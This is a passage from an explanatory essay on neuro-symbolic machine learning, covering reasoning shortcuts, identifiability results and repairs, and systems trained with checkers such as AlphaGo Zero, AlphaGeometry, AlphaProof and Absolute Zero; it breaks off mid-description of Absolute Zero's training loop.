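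The rule also made the system reusable. After the researchers changed the program to handle two-digit numbers, a network trained on single digits got 93.4% of sums right without further training. An ordinary network got 60.9% after training on 15,000 two-digit examples. Marcus describes this advantage for symbolic operations that stay in the finished system.

Labeling a pair of pictures with their sum takes no less work than labeling each digit, because a person has to read both digits to add them. In these experiments, the researchers computed the sums from MNIST's existing digit labels. The results show that a network can learn without concept labels, but this saves human work only on tasks where the answers already exist for other reasons. A recording of when a driver braked might be an example.

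Task labels also vary in how much they reveal. In another DeepProbLog experiment, each picture showed two coins, and the label gave only whether they had landed the same way up. Over 100 runs, just 11% learned the intended meanings of heads and tails, and 56% found no solution. When the researchers added 10 pictures with one coin labelled, 92% of runs succeeded. It may be better to collect a few concept labels than a great many task labels.

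Questions and answers can also act as task labels. The CLEVR dataset pairs computer-generated scenes of simple solids with questions such as "How many red objects are there?" In *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019) built a system in which a detector finds the objects, a parser turns the question into a short program, and an executor runs the program. For the example question, the program filters for red objects and counts them. Filtering gives each object a probability of being red, and the count depends on those probabilities, so training on a wrong count adjusts how the network recognises red. The parser learns by reinforcement, with a reward of 1 for a right answer. The researchers found it essential to train on simple scenes and questions before harder ones.

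The system trained on 5,000 images with 20 questions each. It then identified properties such as colour and shape with about 99% accuracy, although it had no labels for them. In *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025) report that it answered 98.9% of test questions correctly after training on 10% of the data, 14% better than every system they compared it with. That reduction in data is probably the 90% saving that Mao described to Scientific American. The system needed fewer images and questions, but it still needed about 100,000 answers. Its detector had also trained on 4,000 images with the position of every object marked.

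The 2019 system is now outdated for answering questions about pictures, but the researchers have kept developing the idea. Their 2025 article describes versions for video, three-dimensional scenes and robots that move objects.

### Unknown objects and unknown rules

The digit experiments help the network by giving it each digit in a separate picture. Colamonaco, Debot and Marra (2025) removed this help in *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision*. Their system, DeepObjectLog, receives one picture with up to three digits and a label for the total. The network proposes several candidate objects and estimates how likely each one is to be a real object and how likely it is to be each digit. The logic program then sums over both kinds of uncertainty. The network must also reconstruct the picture from its candidates, which discourages it from ignoring parts of the scene.

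The researchers trained the systems on 75% of the possible combinations of digits and tested them on the rest. DeepObjectLog got 90% of totals right on the new combinations. The best purely neural system got 52%, and a system with the same logic but no means of finding objects got 36%. On familiar combinations, the best neural system got 99% and DeepObjectLog got 94%. DeepObjectLog's advantage on new combinations was therefore much larger than its disadvantage on familiar ones, at least for this type of change. Accuracy on the individual objects was only 65% for the new combinations, which suggests that some right totals rested on wrong digits.

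The advantage was smaller on more natural images. On the COCOLogic benchmark, DeepObjectLog learned some concepts without object labels, but it was about as accurate on the task as the neural models it was compared with. Colamonaco and colleagues also tested two general vision-language models on the digit pictures, and the better one got 60% of the new combinations right. Both models were small, untrained on the task and far behind current ones, so this result is weak evidence about whether a modern model would benefit from the rule.

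All these systems need a hand-written rule. Cunnington and colleagues built NSIL, which learns the rule and the concepts together. A symbolic learner proposes a rule, and the network trains on the task labels assuming the rule is right. NSIL then uses the remaining errors and the network's confidence to push the learner towards keeping or changing the rule, and the cycle repeats.

NSIL learned addition from 24,000 pairs of digits and got 97.6% of test sums right. A system given the rule at the start scored the same, and one whose network had trained on digit labels scored 97.5%. With only 5% of the pairs, NSIL scored 87.8%, while the other two scored about 91.5%. Having to learn the rule seems to lower accuracy mainly when data is scarce.

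NSIL can also learn rules harder than arithmetic. In one task, each example was a collection of sets whose elements were pictures of digits. The label was only a yes or no for whether it was possible to choose at most two elements that included a member of every set. From about 1,500 of these labels, NSIL learned a correct rule and recognised 99.3% of the digits.

People still supplied the list of possible concepts and the relations from which to build the rule, such as "even" and "plus nine". In one task, expanding the set of relations raised the time NSIL needed to find the rule from about 8 minutes to 16 hours. For a dashcam, somebody would have to decide in advance that pedestrians, lights and ambulances are the concepts that matter.

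### What small benchmarks can test

Researchers have used digit addition as a test for years, and *DeepProofLog* (2025) still includes it, with longer numbers. Small benchmarks like this are useful because researchers know the true concepts and can compare a system's learned concepts with them, which is much harder when nobody has labelled the data. They can also change the rule or the number of labels while keeping everything else the same. The results are good evidence for premise 1, that a rule can supply information that would otherwise come from labels.

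These experiments are weaker evidence that anyone needs the rule. Trained on 30,000 sums, DeepProbLog got 97.2% of test sums right, or about 98.6% of single digits if its errors are independent. The ladder network got 98.9% of digits right with 100 labelled images and the rest unlabelled. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a few minutes of labelling seems to have helped about as much as 30,000 sums and a logic program. A rule would help more where concepts are expensive to label, such as in medical scans, but a test on MNIST can't show how much.

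The addition rule also has no exceptions, and the ten digits are the only concepts it needs, so a benchmark of this kind can't test what happens when a rule has exceptions or when the designers have forgotten a concept. Most of the test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, so high accuracy on them is almost no evidence of accuracy on altered images.

Dickens and colleagues enforced 243 logical requirements, such as that a traffic light cannot be both red and green, on a trained detector's outputs for a labelled set of driving videos. In a single run, the share of frames without a violation rose from 27.5% to 100%, but the detector's F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms, rose only from 0.457 to 0.461. Requirements like these exclude impossible scenes, but many wrong descriptions of a road are of scenes that could occur.

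## Why right answers do not guarantee right concepts

Suppose a car's network mistakes pedestrians for red lights and red lights for pedestrians. The car should stop for either, so it still stops in the right places. The network's training loss is as low as if it had learned the right concepts, and testing only whether the car stops or goes will not reveal the mistake.

The ambulance described earlier may pass a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian on the road. With this network, it would mistake a pedestrian in front of it for a red light and keep driving. At an empty crossing with a red light, it would mistake the light for a pedestrian and stop. The rules for the car and the ambulance are both correct, and the network behaves as it did in the car.

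This is a reasoning shortcut, and it is the main objection to premise 3, that training a network to satisfy a rule produces the intended function. Marconato and colleagues, whose overview brings together most of the theory, point out that a shortcut is harmless if people only want right answers on the original task, but becomes a problem when they use the concepts for something else. In one reinforcement learning task from the overview, an agent had to reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before reaching a door. It could swap the two concepts without losing reward or learning more slowly, but the swap can be harmful when the agent uses the concepts in new tasks.

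Shortcuts also undermine formal proofs about a network. An engineer might prove that a car always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is active. If that concept responds to red lights instead of pedestrians, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will stop for pedestrians.

### Why more data does not help

With ordinary labels, more examples usually bring a network closer to the intended function. With task labels and a rule, they may not, for the following reason:

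1. The training loss depends on the concepts only through the final answer. The semantic loss, for instance, is the same however the probability is divided among the combinations that fit the task label.
2. "Red light only" and "pedestrian only" both lead to "stop". Take a perfect network and alter it so that it reports "red light only" for every picture of a pedestrian alone.
3. The answer for each of those pictures is still "stop", so the loss on every picture is the same as before.
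4. The perfect network had the lowest possible loss, so the altered network has it too.

Every new picture adds the same amount to the loss of both networks, so more pictures can't help tell them apart. This holds even if the labels contain no errors, the rule is complete, and every combination of lights and pedestrians appears in the data, but it assumes that the network is flexible enough to learn the altered classification. In 2024 Yang and colleagues proved a more general version, which Marconato and colleagues include in their work. If any answer has more than one possible explanation, a sufficiently flexible network can have zero loss on the answers and unlimited loss on the concepts.

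Even when a shortcut exists, training may not find it. When several solutions have the same loss, which one training reaches depends on factors such as the network's starting weights and which concepts are easier to learn. In most runs of the coin experiment described earlier, the network failed to learn the intended meanings, whereas in digit addition it usually learns them. Much of the difference comes from how many shortcuts each task allows.

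### Counting the shortcuts

A network's treatment of concepts can be written as a map, α, from the true combination of concepts in a picture to the combination the network reports. Let β be the rule, which turns a combination into an answer. The number of shortcuts is then:

number of shortcuts = Σ 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data} − 1

The sum runs over all maps α that the network can learn, and g stands for a true combination. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore counts the maps that preserve every answer and subtracts one for the intended map.

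The number of maps that preserve the answers is easy to calculate if the network can learn any map and the training data include every combination. If M combinations share an answer, the network can output any of the M for each of them, which gives M to the power M possibilities. The total is the product of these numbers over all the answers.

For example, the answer to exclusive-or is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, so 00 and 11 give 0, while 01 and 10 give 1. There are 2² × 2² = 16 ways to map these combinations to one another without changing the answers. One map reads every bit correctly, and the other 15 are shortcuts. But if the same network reads each bit from a separate picture, it can learn only four maps, which read the bits correctly, flip them, call them all 0 or call them all 1. The last two always give the answer 0, so flipping is the only shortcut left.

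The car's rule is an "or", so one combination gives "go" and three give "stop". That makes 1¹ × 3³ = 27 maps that preserve the answers, and 26 of them are shortcuts. With 15 of the 27, the ambulance would fail to stop in at least one kind of scene with a pedestrian.

A dashcam takes one picture of the whole scene. If one network were instead given a picture of only the traffic light and another a picture of only the pavement, no shortcuts would remain for the car. "Go" would force both networks to detect nothing when there was no red light or pedestrian. A scene with only a red light would then force the first network to detect the light, and a scene with only a pedestrian would force the second to detect the pedestrian.

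Reading each picture separately has a much larger effect on digit addition. If one network read both pictures together, about 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps would preserve every sum. If the same network reads each picture separately, only the intended map does, because two pictures of the digit d must give a sum of 2d, so each must be read as d. The good results therefore depend a lot on the researchers' decision to supply each digit in its own picture.

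Even with separate pictures, shortcuts are possible again if the training data include too few combinations. Marconato and colleagues give an example with only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 maps fit the data and 59 of them are shortcuts. In one of these shortcuts, the network reports every 4 as a 3, every 5 as a 6, every 3 as a 1 and every 2 as a 4.

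Adding two sums to the training data, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, removes the ambiguity. The first forces the network to read a 5 correctly, and the existing sum 4 + 5 = 9 then forces it to read a 4 correctly, which leaves six maps. The second settles the 3, and the existing sum 3 + 2 = 5 then settles the 2. The added sums help because they combine the digits in new ways, whereas a million more pictures of 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 would leave all 60 maps in place.

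The count depends on four things in the formula: the rule, the combinations in the training data, the maps the network can learn, and the condition a map must meet to reach the lowest loss. Here the condition is only that the answers are right, but researchers can make the condition stricter by adding terms to the loss.

### When right answers are enough

Bortolotti and colleagues proved in 2025 that if a task has no shortcuts, a network that predicts the answers as well as possible must also have learned the right concepts. Marconato and colleagues call this an identifiability theorem, because the data identify a single solution.

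The theorem applies only when the concepts contain everything that determines the answer, each picture has one true combination of concepts, and each combination leads to one answer. A concept the designers forgot could violate the first condition, and fog could violate the second.

The formula counts only maps that output a single combination, but a network can split its probability between combinations, such as 60% on one and 40% on another. The theorem therefore also requires that splitting probability between combinations with different answers always makes the system less confident in its answer. DeepProbLog and the semantic loss meet this condition, as do some versions of fuzzy logic. Even then, the guarantee assumes unlimited data and the lowest possible loss, and it covers only pictures like those in training.

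Real networks make some mistakes, so we also need to know how wrong the concepts can be when nearly all the answers are right. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth answered this in 2023 for tasks where the same network reads k separate pictures. Their answer applies when the task is k-unambiguous, meaning that k copies of one concept never give the same answer as k copies of another. Addition meets this condition, because sums such as 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 differ, but exclusive-or doesn't, because 00 and 11 both give 0.

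To see why the bound holds, suppose a network misreads a 3 as a 4 with probability ε. When two independent pictures both show a 3, it misreads both as 4s with probability ε², which makes the sum wrong. The error on the answers is therefore at least ε² times the share of examples with two 3s. So the concept error is at most a constant times the square root of the answer error, or the kth root for k pictures.

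This guarantee is weak, because an answer error of 1% would still allow a concept error of 10% or more. For addition, the concept error is much lower in practice, because misreading one digit usually makes the sum wrong. Halving the concept error that the guarantee permits takes roughly four times as many training examples when each example has two pictures, and 32 times as many when each has five.

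The reasoning also depends on examples in which all the pictures show the same concept. The training set with only 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 has none, so it allows 59 shortcuts even though addition is unambiguous.

Even when a task has no shortcuts, a network can learn some concepts better than others. Suppose the label is the larger of two digits, and all digits are equally common. The label is then 9 in 19% of examples but 0 in only 1%. Tsamoura and colleagues found that networks should learn 9 more easily than 0 in this case, although a label of 0 means that both digits are 0. If all labels are equally common instead, 0 becomes easier to learn than 9.

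In *Deciphering Raw Data in Neuro-Symbolic Learning with Provable Guarantees*, Tao, Huang and colleagues (2023) developed a test for abductive learning that uses the positions of symbols. In one of their tasks, each example has three pictures of bits, and the third bit is always the logical AND of the first two. The possible examples are 000, 010, 100 and 111. If these are equally common, 2/7 of the 0s are in first position, 2/7 in second and 3/7 in third. For the 1s, the shares are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. A network can learn from unlabelled pictures which positions each shape tends to occupy, and comparing these with the expected shares indicates which shape is a 0.

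The shares form a matrix with one row for each symbol. Tao and colleagues prove that positions are enough to recover the symbols if the matrix has full row rank, meaning no row is a weighted sum of the others. If the training data contained only pairs of bits whose "and" is 0, both rows would be (1/2, 1/2), so the matrix would not have full row rank. Adding labelled pairs whose "and" is 1 would fix this. Calculating the matrix requires knowing or assuming how common each symbol is.

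The test predicted the experiments' outcomes well. Binary addition equations contain four symbols, counting the plus and equals signs, and their matrix has rank 4. Networks trained on them learned to recognise the symbols with over 99% accuracy on MNIST. Decimal equations contain 12 symbols, but their matrix has a rank of only 7, and a network trained on positions got fewer than half of the symbols right. On randomly generated rules, networks mostly did well when the test passed and performed close to chance when it failed.

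Learning can still succeed when a task fails the test. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work that did learn from decimal equations by assuming that similar pictures show the same symbol. Passing the test doesn't fully guarantee success either, because the theorem applies to a loss based on positions, and the usual abductive loss is only an upper bound on that loss, up to a constant.

The problem is worse when a system has to learn the rule as well as the concepts, as NSIL did, because it can combine wrong concepts with a wrong rule and still get every training answer right. For example, if a system learns to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd from data that never contain an even digit followed by an odd one, its rule can be correct for all the other cases and wrong for this one. Marconato and colleagues report that such joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones, and that labels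 for the concepts don't necessarily lead to the right rule.

### Checking a task before training

The number of maps that preserve the answers depends on the task, not on a trained network, so researchers can calculate it in advance. The benchmark suite rsbench, which Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024, includes a tool for this called countrss. The tool represents each map as a table of zeros and ones and writes the conditions on it as a logical formula. Each solution of the formula is one map that preserves the answers. There are usually too many solutions to list, so the tool estimates their number with an approximate counting program. It also assumes that the network processes each object separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large.

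People may care more about whether any shortcuts exist than about how many there are. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, wrote a program that checks for shortcuts by searching for a second way to assign concepts to a network's outputs. An exhaustive search that finds none proves that the intended assignment is the only one.

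A simpler test for shortcuts is to swap two concepts. If the swap turns a valid assignment into another valid one, the task has a shortcut. But a task can have shortcuts even when no swap works. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each output to be one more than the one before it, with 0 following 2 as on a clock. Swapping any two values breaks the rules, but the orders 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 both satisfy them.

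Takemura and colleagues prove that certifying the absence of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so there is probably no quick test that works for every task. A proposed shortcut is easy to verify, but showing that none exists may take a search that grows exponentially with the size of the task. Counting shortcuts and finding the smallest repair are also computationally hard.

Current benchmarks are small enough for the program to handle. It took about half a second or less on eight rsbench tasks, although it stopped after finding 10,000 assignments. For a digit task with four sums, it found two shortcuts, and both disappeared once each output had to stand for a different concept. Both driving tasks reached the 10,000 limit. However, the program had only two to eight made-up examples for each non-digit task, so a real training set might rule out many of these shortcuts.

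When a task has shortcuts, Takemura and colleagues repair it by fixing the meaning of one output at a time. In principle, this can take few labels. Suppose a task has four outputs, and the rules say that the first and last add up to 3 and the middle two add up to 3. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy these rules. If a person identifies the first output as 0, two assignments remain, and identifying the second output as 1 leaves one. Counting each answer as a single label assumes that the network uses its outputs consistently.

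On BDD-OIA, a benchmark of dashcam images, the same repair had to fix all 21 concepts. Xu (2026) notes in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* that one of them, whether the road is clear, follows from four of the others. The rules still saved almost no concept labelling in this version of the task.

The repair failed on the other driving task, SDD-OIA, even after 100 rounds. Takemura and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the problem, but that can't be the whole explanation, because each round should fix an output that was still free. There are only 21 outputs, so 21 rounds should have been enough. The cause may be a fault in the program or in how they encoded the task.

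Takemura and colleagues also describe shortcuts in terms of symmetries, which they define as relabellings of the concepts that turn every valid assignment into another valid one. Xu points out that their definition applies the same relabelling everywhere, which makes no sense when some concepts are colours and others are shapes. Forcing one benchmark to fit this definition made 90.91% of the pairs of solutions look unrelated. With a separate relabelling for each position, every pair was related by a symmetry.

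Xu then checked where shortcuts appear in trained networks. Ten runs on digit arithmetic produced 94 cases in which a network misread digits but still got the right answer. All of them occurred when the product of two digits was 0. If one digit is 0, the product is 0 whatever the other digit is, so misreading the other digit doesn't change the answer. When Xu changed the rule to give 7 the role of 0, the errors occurred with 7 instead.

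Most of these cases look like ordinary misreadings rather than systematic confusion. Random errors at the networks' own error rates would have produced 6.2 such cases per run, and 9.4 occurred. Another 12 answers were also ambiguous according to the theory, but no shortcuts appeared there. The number of possible shortcuts may therefore be a poor guide to how often networks learn them.

### Repairs and their cost in labels

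The example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 is small enough to compare several repairs exactly. The table assumes that each repair works perfectly and that the same network reads each picture separately.

| Repair | What it changes in the count | Maps left out of 60 | Human input it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label some 5s and 3s | Condition for the lowest loss | 1 | Concept labels for two digits |
| Add 5 + 5 and 5 + 3 | Training combinations | 1 | Two task labels |
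| Also predict the product | Rule | 4 | A second rule and a second task label per example |
| Also predict whether the first digit is larger | Rule | 15 | A second rule and a second task label per example |
| Reconstruct the pictures from the concepts | Condition for the lowest loss | 36 | None |

**Concept labels** are the most direct repair because they add a penalty for every wrong concept. Ten labelled pictures were enough in the coin experiment. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, concept labels removed all shortcuts in digit arithmetic and in two benchmarks with pictures of simple shapes, but not all of them on BDD-OIA. A flexible network can learn the labelled combinations of concepts and still confuse the rest, so in the worst case people have to label every combination, which means more than a million for twenty yes-or-no concepts.

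**Prototypes** need fewer labels. People label a few examples of each concept, and the network represents the concept by the average of their internal features. It then classifies a new picture by its distance from these averages. Andolfi and Giunchiglia showed in 2025 that this can reduce the number of reasoning shortcuts, where wrong concepts still give right answers, as much as full concept labels do if the pictures of each concept form a separate cluster. As with concept labels, the published results show success on digits and simple shapes but not on BDD-OIA. A pedestrian half hidden behind a parked car may not be close to any average.

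Training on more tasks makes the rule stricter. If the car's network also trains on the ambulance's decisions in emergencies, the number of shortcuts falls from 26 to 3. With those 3, the network only confuses whether a scene with a pedestrian also has a red light, which doesn't affect either vehicle's decision. But someone has to provide the right decisions for the emergencies, and it isn't always obvious which extra task will help.

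Marconato and colleagues write that training a network to predict both the sum and the product of two digits leaves only the intended map. This is wrong for their two training pairs, because swapping the digits in a pair changes neither its sum nor its product. The network can still swap 4 with 5, 2 with 3, or both, so the table lists four maps, including the intended one. Adding 4 + 2 = 6 to the training data would rule out the swaps.

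People can also edit the rule itself. Suppose they add that a traffic light is never red and green at once. If a picture shows a pedestrian and a green light, the network can no longer classify the pedestrian as a red light, as long as it recognises green lights correctly. Editing the rule takes an expert's time but no labels. The overview lists no experiments that test this approach, and it isn't always possible, since editing the rule of addition would change what addition means.

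Reconstruction requires no labels. A second network has to redraw the original picture from the reported concepts, so training penalizes the system if it reports a 2 and a 5 as the same digit. Reconstruction doesn't prevent the network from giving four digits four different wrong names, and 36 of the 60 maps give every digit a different name. It removed the shortcuts in some digit experiments, but redrawing a street from a list of concepts is much harder. Contrastive learning is easier to train. It encourages a network to report the same concepts for slightly altered copies of a picture and different ones for different pictures, though nobody has proved that it reduces the number of shortcuts.

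If the only problem is wrong names, people can correct them after training by looking at a few examples of each concept. This would work for those 36 maps but not for the other 24, because renaming can't separate digits that the network has merged.

**Separate processing** limits the maps the network can learn. By the calculations above, it removes 14 of the 15 shortcuts for exclusive-or and all of them for "or" and for full digit addition, but it did not remove every shortcut in a benchmark with several coloured shapes per picture. It needs no concept labels if the objects are already separate, but the objects in a dashcam picture first have to be located. People can draw boxes around them or use an existing detector, which was usually trained on boxes that other people drew.

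*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) instead changes how the rule and the network are connected. It ties each output of the network to one logical statement, so that when a rule is broken, the correction goes directly to the output responsible. One task removes all labels for the digit 6 and adds the rule that if a picture looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule without learning anything about 6s by never reporting a 9 for an upside-down picture. Takemura and Inoue report that their method reduces both this kind of shortcut and those caused by wrong concepts. Marconato and colleagues show that the number of possible shortcuts is the same for every system that applies the rule correctly, so any such improvement must come from which solution the training finds.

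Pretrained models can supply concept labels in place of people. A vision-language model could list the lights and pedestrians in each dashcam picture, which changes the same part of the count as human labels do. However, its mistakes would then become training targets. Marconato and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which such models got even basic visual concepts wrong. Current models are better, so their labels are probably more accurate, but new experiments are needed to show whether they are accurate enough to remove shortcuts on a benchmark like BDD-OIA. Using these models also brings back a great deal of human input indirectly, because they were trained on pictures that people captioned.

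**Ensembles** leave the count unchanged but can show which concepts are unreliable. A method called BEARS trains several networks on the same task and rewards them for outputting different concepts while getting the answers right. One network may label pedestrians as red lights, and another may label red lights as pedestrians. All the networks will label green lights the same way if the rule allows only one meaning for them. Averaging the outputs therefore gives high confidence for green lights and low confidence for the other two. Five to ten networks were enough in the experiments.

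A single network often can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because many systems treat concepts as independent to make the calculations faster. Suppose the rule is exclusive-or, the true bits are 1 and 0, and the data don't show whether the network has flipped them. The network should give 50% to "1 and 0" and 50% to "0 and 1". But if it treats the bits as independent and gives each a 50% chance of being 1, it also gives 25% to "1 and 1", which leads to the wrong answer. Training penalises this, so the network becomes confident in one reading without support from the data. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids the problem with a single model that fills in the concepts step by step, and it did as well as BEARS or better in tests.

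Knowing which concepts are doubtful also reduces the labelling needed, because people can label only the concepts on which the ensemble's members disagree instead of everything in a picture. Marconato and colleagues report that this took fewer concept labels than relying on the uncertainty of an ordinary neuro-symbolic system, which often assigns high confidence to concepts it has wrong.

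## Systems trained on games, code and formal proof

In the perception experiments, a rule's usefulness depended on how accurately the network recognised what was in the picture. Board games, computer programs and formal proofs already consist of symbols, so a program can determine who won a game of Go, what a piece of code outputs or whether a proof is valid without a network having to recognise anything first.

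People normally supply both the problems a system trains on and the answers, but a checker replaces only the answers. The systems in this section differ most in where their problems come from.

### Go, chess and shogi

AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from human experts' moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and learned only from games against itself. In DeepMind's announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained that human expertise can be expensive, unreliable or unavailable.

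For each position, AlphaGo Zero's network outputs a probability for every move and a value that predicts the winner. A search program then runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. It favours moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions, with a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. The share of simulations that try a move becomes the training target for that move's probability. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, which is the target for the value. Apart from a penalty on large weights, the loss is:

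loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a)

Here z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is the network's value, π(a) is the share of the search's simulations that try move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for that move. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.2, but the search tries it in 800 of 1,600 simulations. Training then pushes the probability towards 0.5. The search usually finds stronger moves than the network does alone, so the network improves by copying it. The better network then makes the next search stronger.

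Like the provisional labels in abductive learning, these targets depend partly on the network's own predictions and can be wrong. In Go, however, the rules alone determine who has won a finished game. If the opponent finds the right reply, a move that the network overrates will tend to lose games, and training will correct the error. But the opponent is the same network, so a weakness it never exploits can persist.

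Human examples were unnecessary in Go and may have been a handicap. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained the same type of network on human experts' moves. This network was stronger at first and always predicted human moves better, but the self-trained player beat it within 24 hours of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but also human data and hand-designed features.

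People still supplied the rules, the search algorithm and the design of the network. Silver, Lillicrap and colleagues (2017) showed that little of this was specific to Go. Their program AlphaZero used one algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, was given only the rules of each game, and reached a superhuman level within 24 hours. It needed separate training for each game, since a network trained on Go can't play chess.

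### Geometry

Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, so self-play produces all the positions a network needs. Mathematics has no equivalent starting point, so Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, generated theorems at random. Their system, AlphaGeometry, combines a language model with a deduction engine, which applies geometric and algebraic rules to known facts until it finds a proof or nothing new follows.

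The engine can't solve problems that require an extra point. One example is proving that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle where AB and AC are equally long. Adding the midpoint D of BC makes the proof easy, because the triangles ABD and ACD have matching sides. But D isn't in the theorem's statement, and one could add infinitely many points.

The researchers obtained examples of useful extra points by working backwards:

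1. A program generated nearly a billion random sets of premises, each describing a figure.
2. The engine deduced everything it could from each set.
3. For each conclusion, the program traced which premises the proof had used.
4. If the proof needed a point that the statement of the theorem did not, the program moved the construction of that point from the premises into the proof.

This gave more than 100 million theorems with proofs, and about 9% of the proofs included an extra point. A language model with random starting weights learned to predict the text of all the proofs, then trained further on those with an extra point. On a new problem, the engine runs first. If the engine gets stuck, the model adds a point and the engine tries again.

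AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Its engine solved 14 alone and 18 with human-designed heuristics for adding points. With GPT-4, a general language model from 2023, proposing the points, the engine solved 15. The ten-problem gap suggests that AlphaGeometry's own language model learned something from the engine's examples that GPT-4 had not learned from human text.

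People still wrote the deduction rules, chose the constructions for the random figures and translated the test problems into a special language. That language can express only 75% of the IMO's non-combinatorial geometry problems since 2000. More training would not help with the rest, because the engine cannot represent them.

### Formal proof

Lean, a proof assistant, covers far more of mathematics. A user proves a statement with commands called tactics, each of which simplifies the goal or splits it into smaller ones. A small trusted program, the kernel, then checks the complete proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. A network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, a tree search explores the suggestions, and Lean carries them out.

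Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. If a goal splits into two parts that need three and five more steps, the estimate counts only the longer part and is −5, not −8. This encourages the system to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

To create practice problems for AlphaProof, researchers collected about a million problems in ordinary language and had a language model translate them into about 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each. The model often made mistakes, and its first attempt was right only 60% of the time on 50 representative IMO problems. But a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, and AlphaProof can practice by trying both to prove and to disprove it. A bad translation therefore makes practice less relevant without rewarding a false proof. Translation errors matter more when people rely on a proof to answer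 the original question.

The training program more often selects statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. It trains on the steps of each proof or disproof that Lean accepts and discards failed attempts. Results on problems kept out of training improved steadily during 80,000 processor-days of training. The final network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 search simulations, which earlier versions could not match even with far more search.

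AlphaProof needed much more human input than AlphaGo Zero. Its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's public library. These human demonstrations still made up 10% of each batch during reinforcement learning. Experts also translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand to train the translator.

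For hard problems, AlphaProof generates hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them before retrying the original. With up to 500 processor-days per problem, this raised its score on past IMO problems, excluding geometry, from 43.7% to 58.3%. At the 2024 IMO, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems after experts had translated them into Lean. A later version of AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem. Their combined score of 28 out of 42 was equivalent to a silver medal, the first time an AI had reached that level.

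AlphaProof's results varied a lot by subject. With the extra training, it solved 75.7% of past problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, translating 33.3% of test problems correctly, compared with 81.3% in algebra. Combinatorics may be harder, but poor translations would also have left the network with less relevant practice.

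Competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, whereas research often requires new ones. Engineer News (2026) reports that a successor, AlphaProof Nexus, solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The method can therefore produce new mathematics, although the system was also given these problems as ready-made statements.

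### Absolute Zero, step by step

AlphaProof still needed a million problems from people. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write its own problems. The model alternates between proposing programming tasks and solving them, and a Python executor checks both the tasks and the solutions.

Every task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the model proposes a program that removes duplicates from a list and adds up the squares of the remaining numbers, with the input [3, 1, 3, 2]. The output is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. Hiding different parts gives three types of task:

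| Task type | What the model receives | What it must supply | What the executor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and [3, 1, 3, 2] | The output | Whether the answer is 14 |
| Abduction | The program and 14 | An input | Whether the program returns 14 for it |
| Induction | Several inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program | Whether it gives the right output for these inputs and for hidden ones |

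For abduction, [1, 2, 3] is as good an answer as the original list. No one has to anticipate it, because the executor runs the program on whatever input the model supplies.

One round of training goes as follows:

1. **Propose.** The model sees a few of its earlier tasks and must write a different one. For deduction and abduction, it supplies a program and an input. For induction, it takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description.
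2. **Validate.** The executor runs the program and records the output, which becomes the right answer. It rejects programs that crash, return nothing or use packages on a banned list. It also runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, although a program that flips a coin would pass half the time.
3. **Solve.** The model attempts the task several times without seeing the hidden part.
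4. **Reward the solver.** A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer in the right format −0.5, and a badly formatted answer −1.
5. **Reward the proposer.** If the solver succeeds on a share r of its attempts, the proposer earns 1 − r. It earns 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and −1 if the task is invalid.
6. **Update.** The training program compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type, divides the difference by the standard deviation, and makes the better-rewarded outputs more likely.

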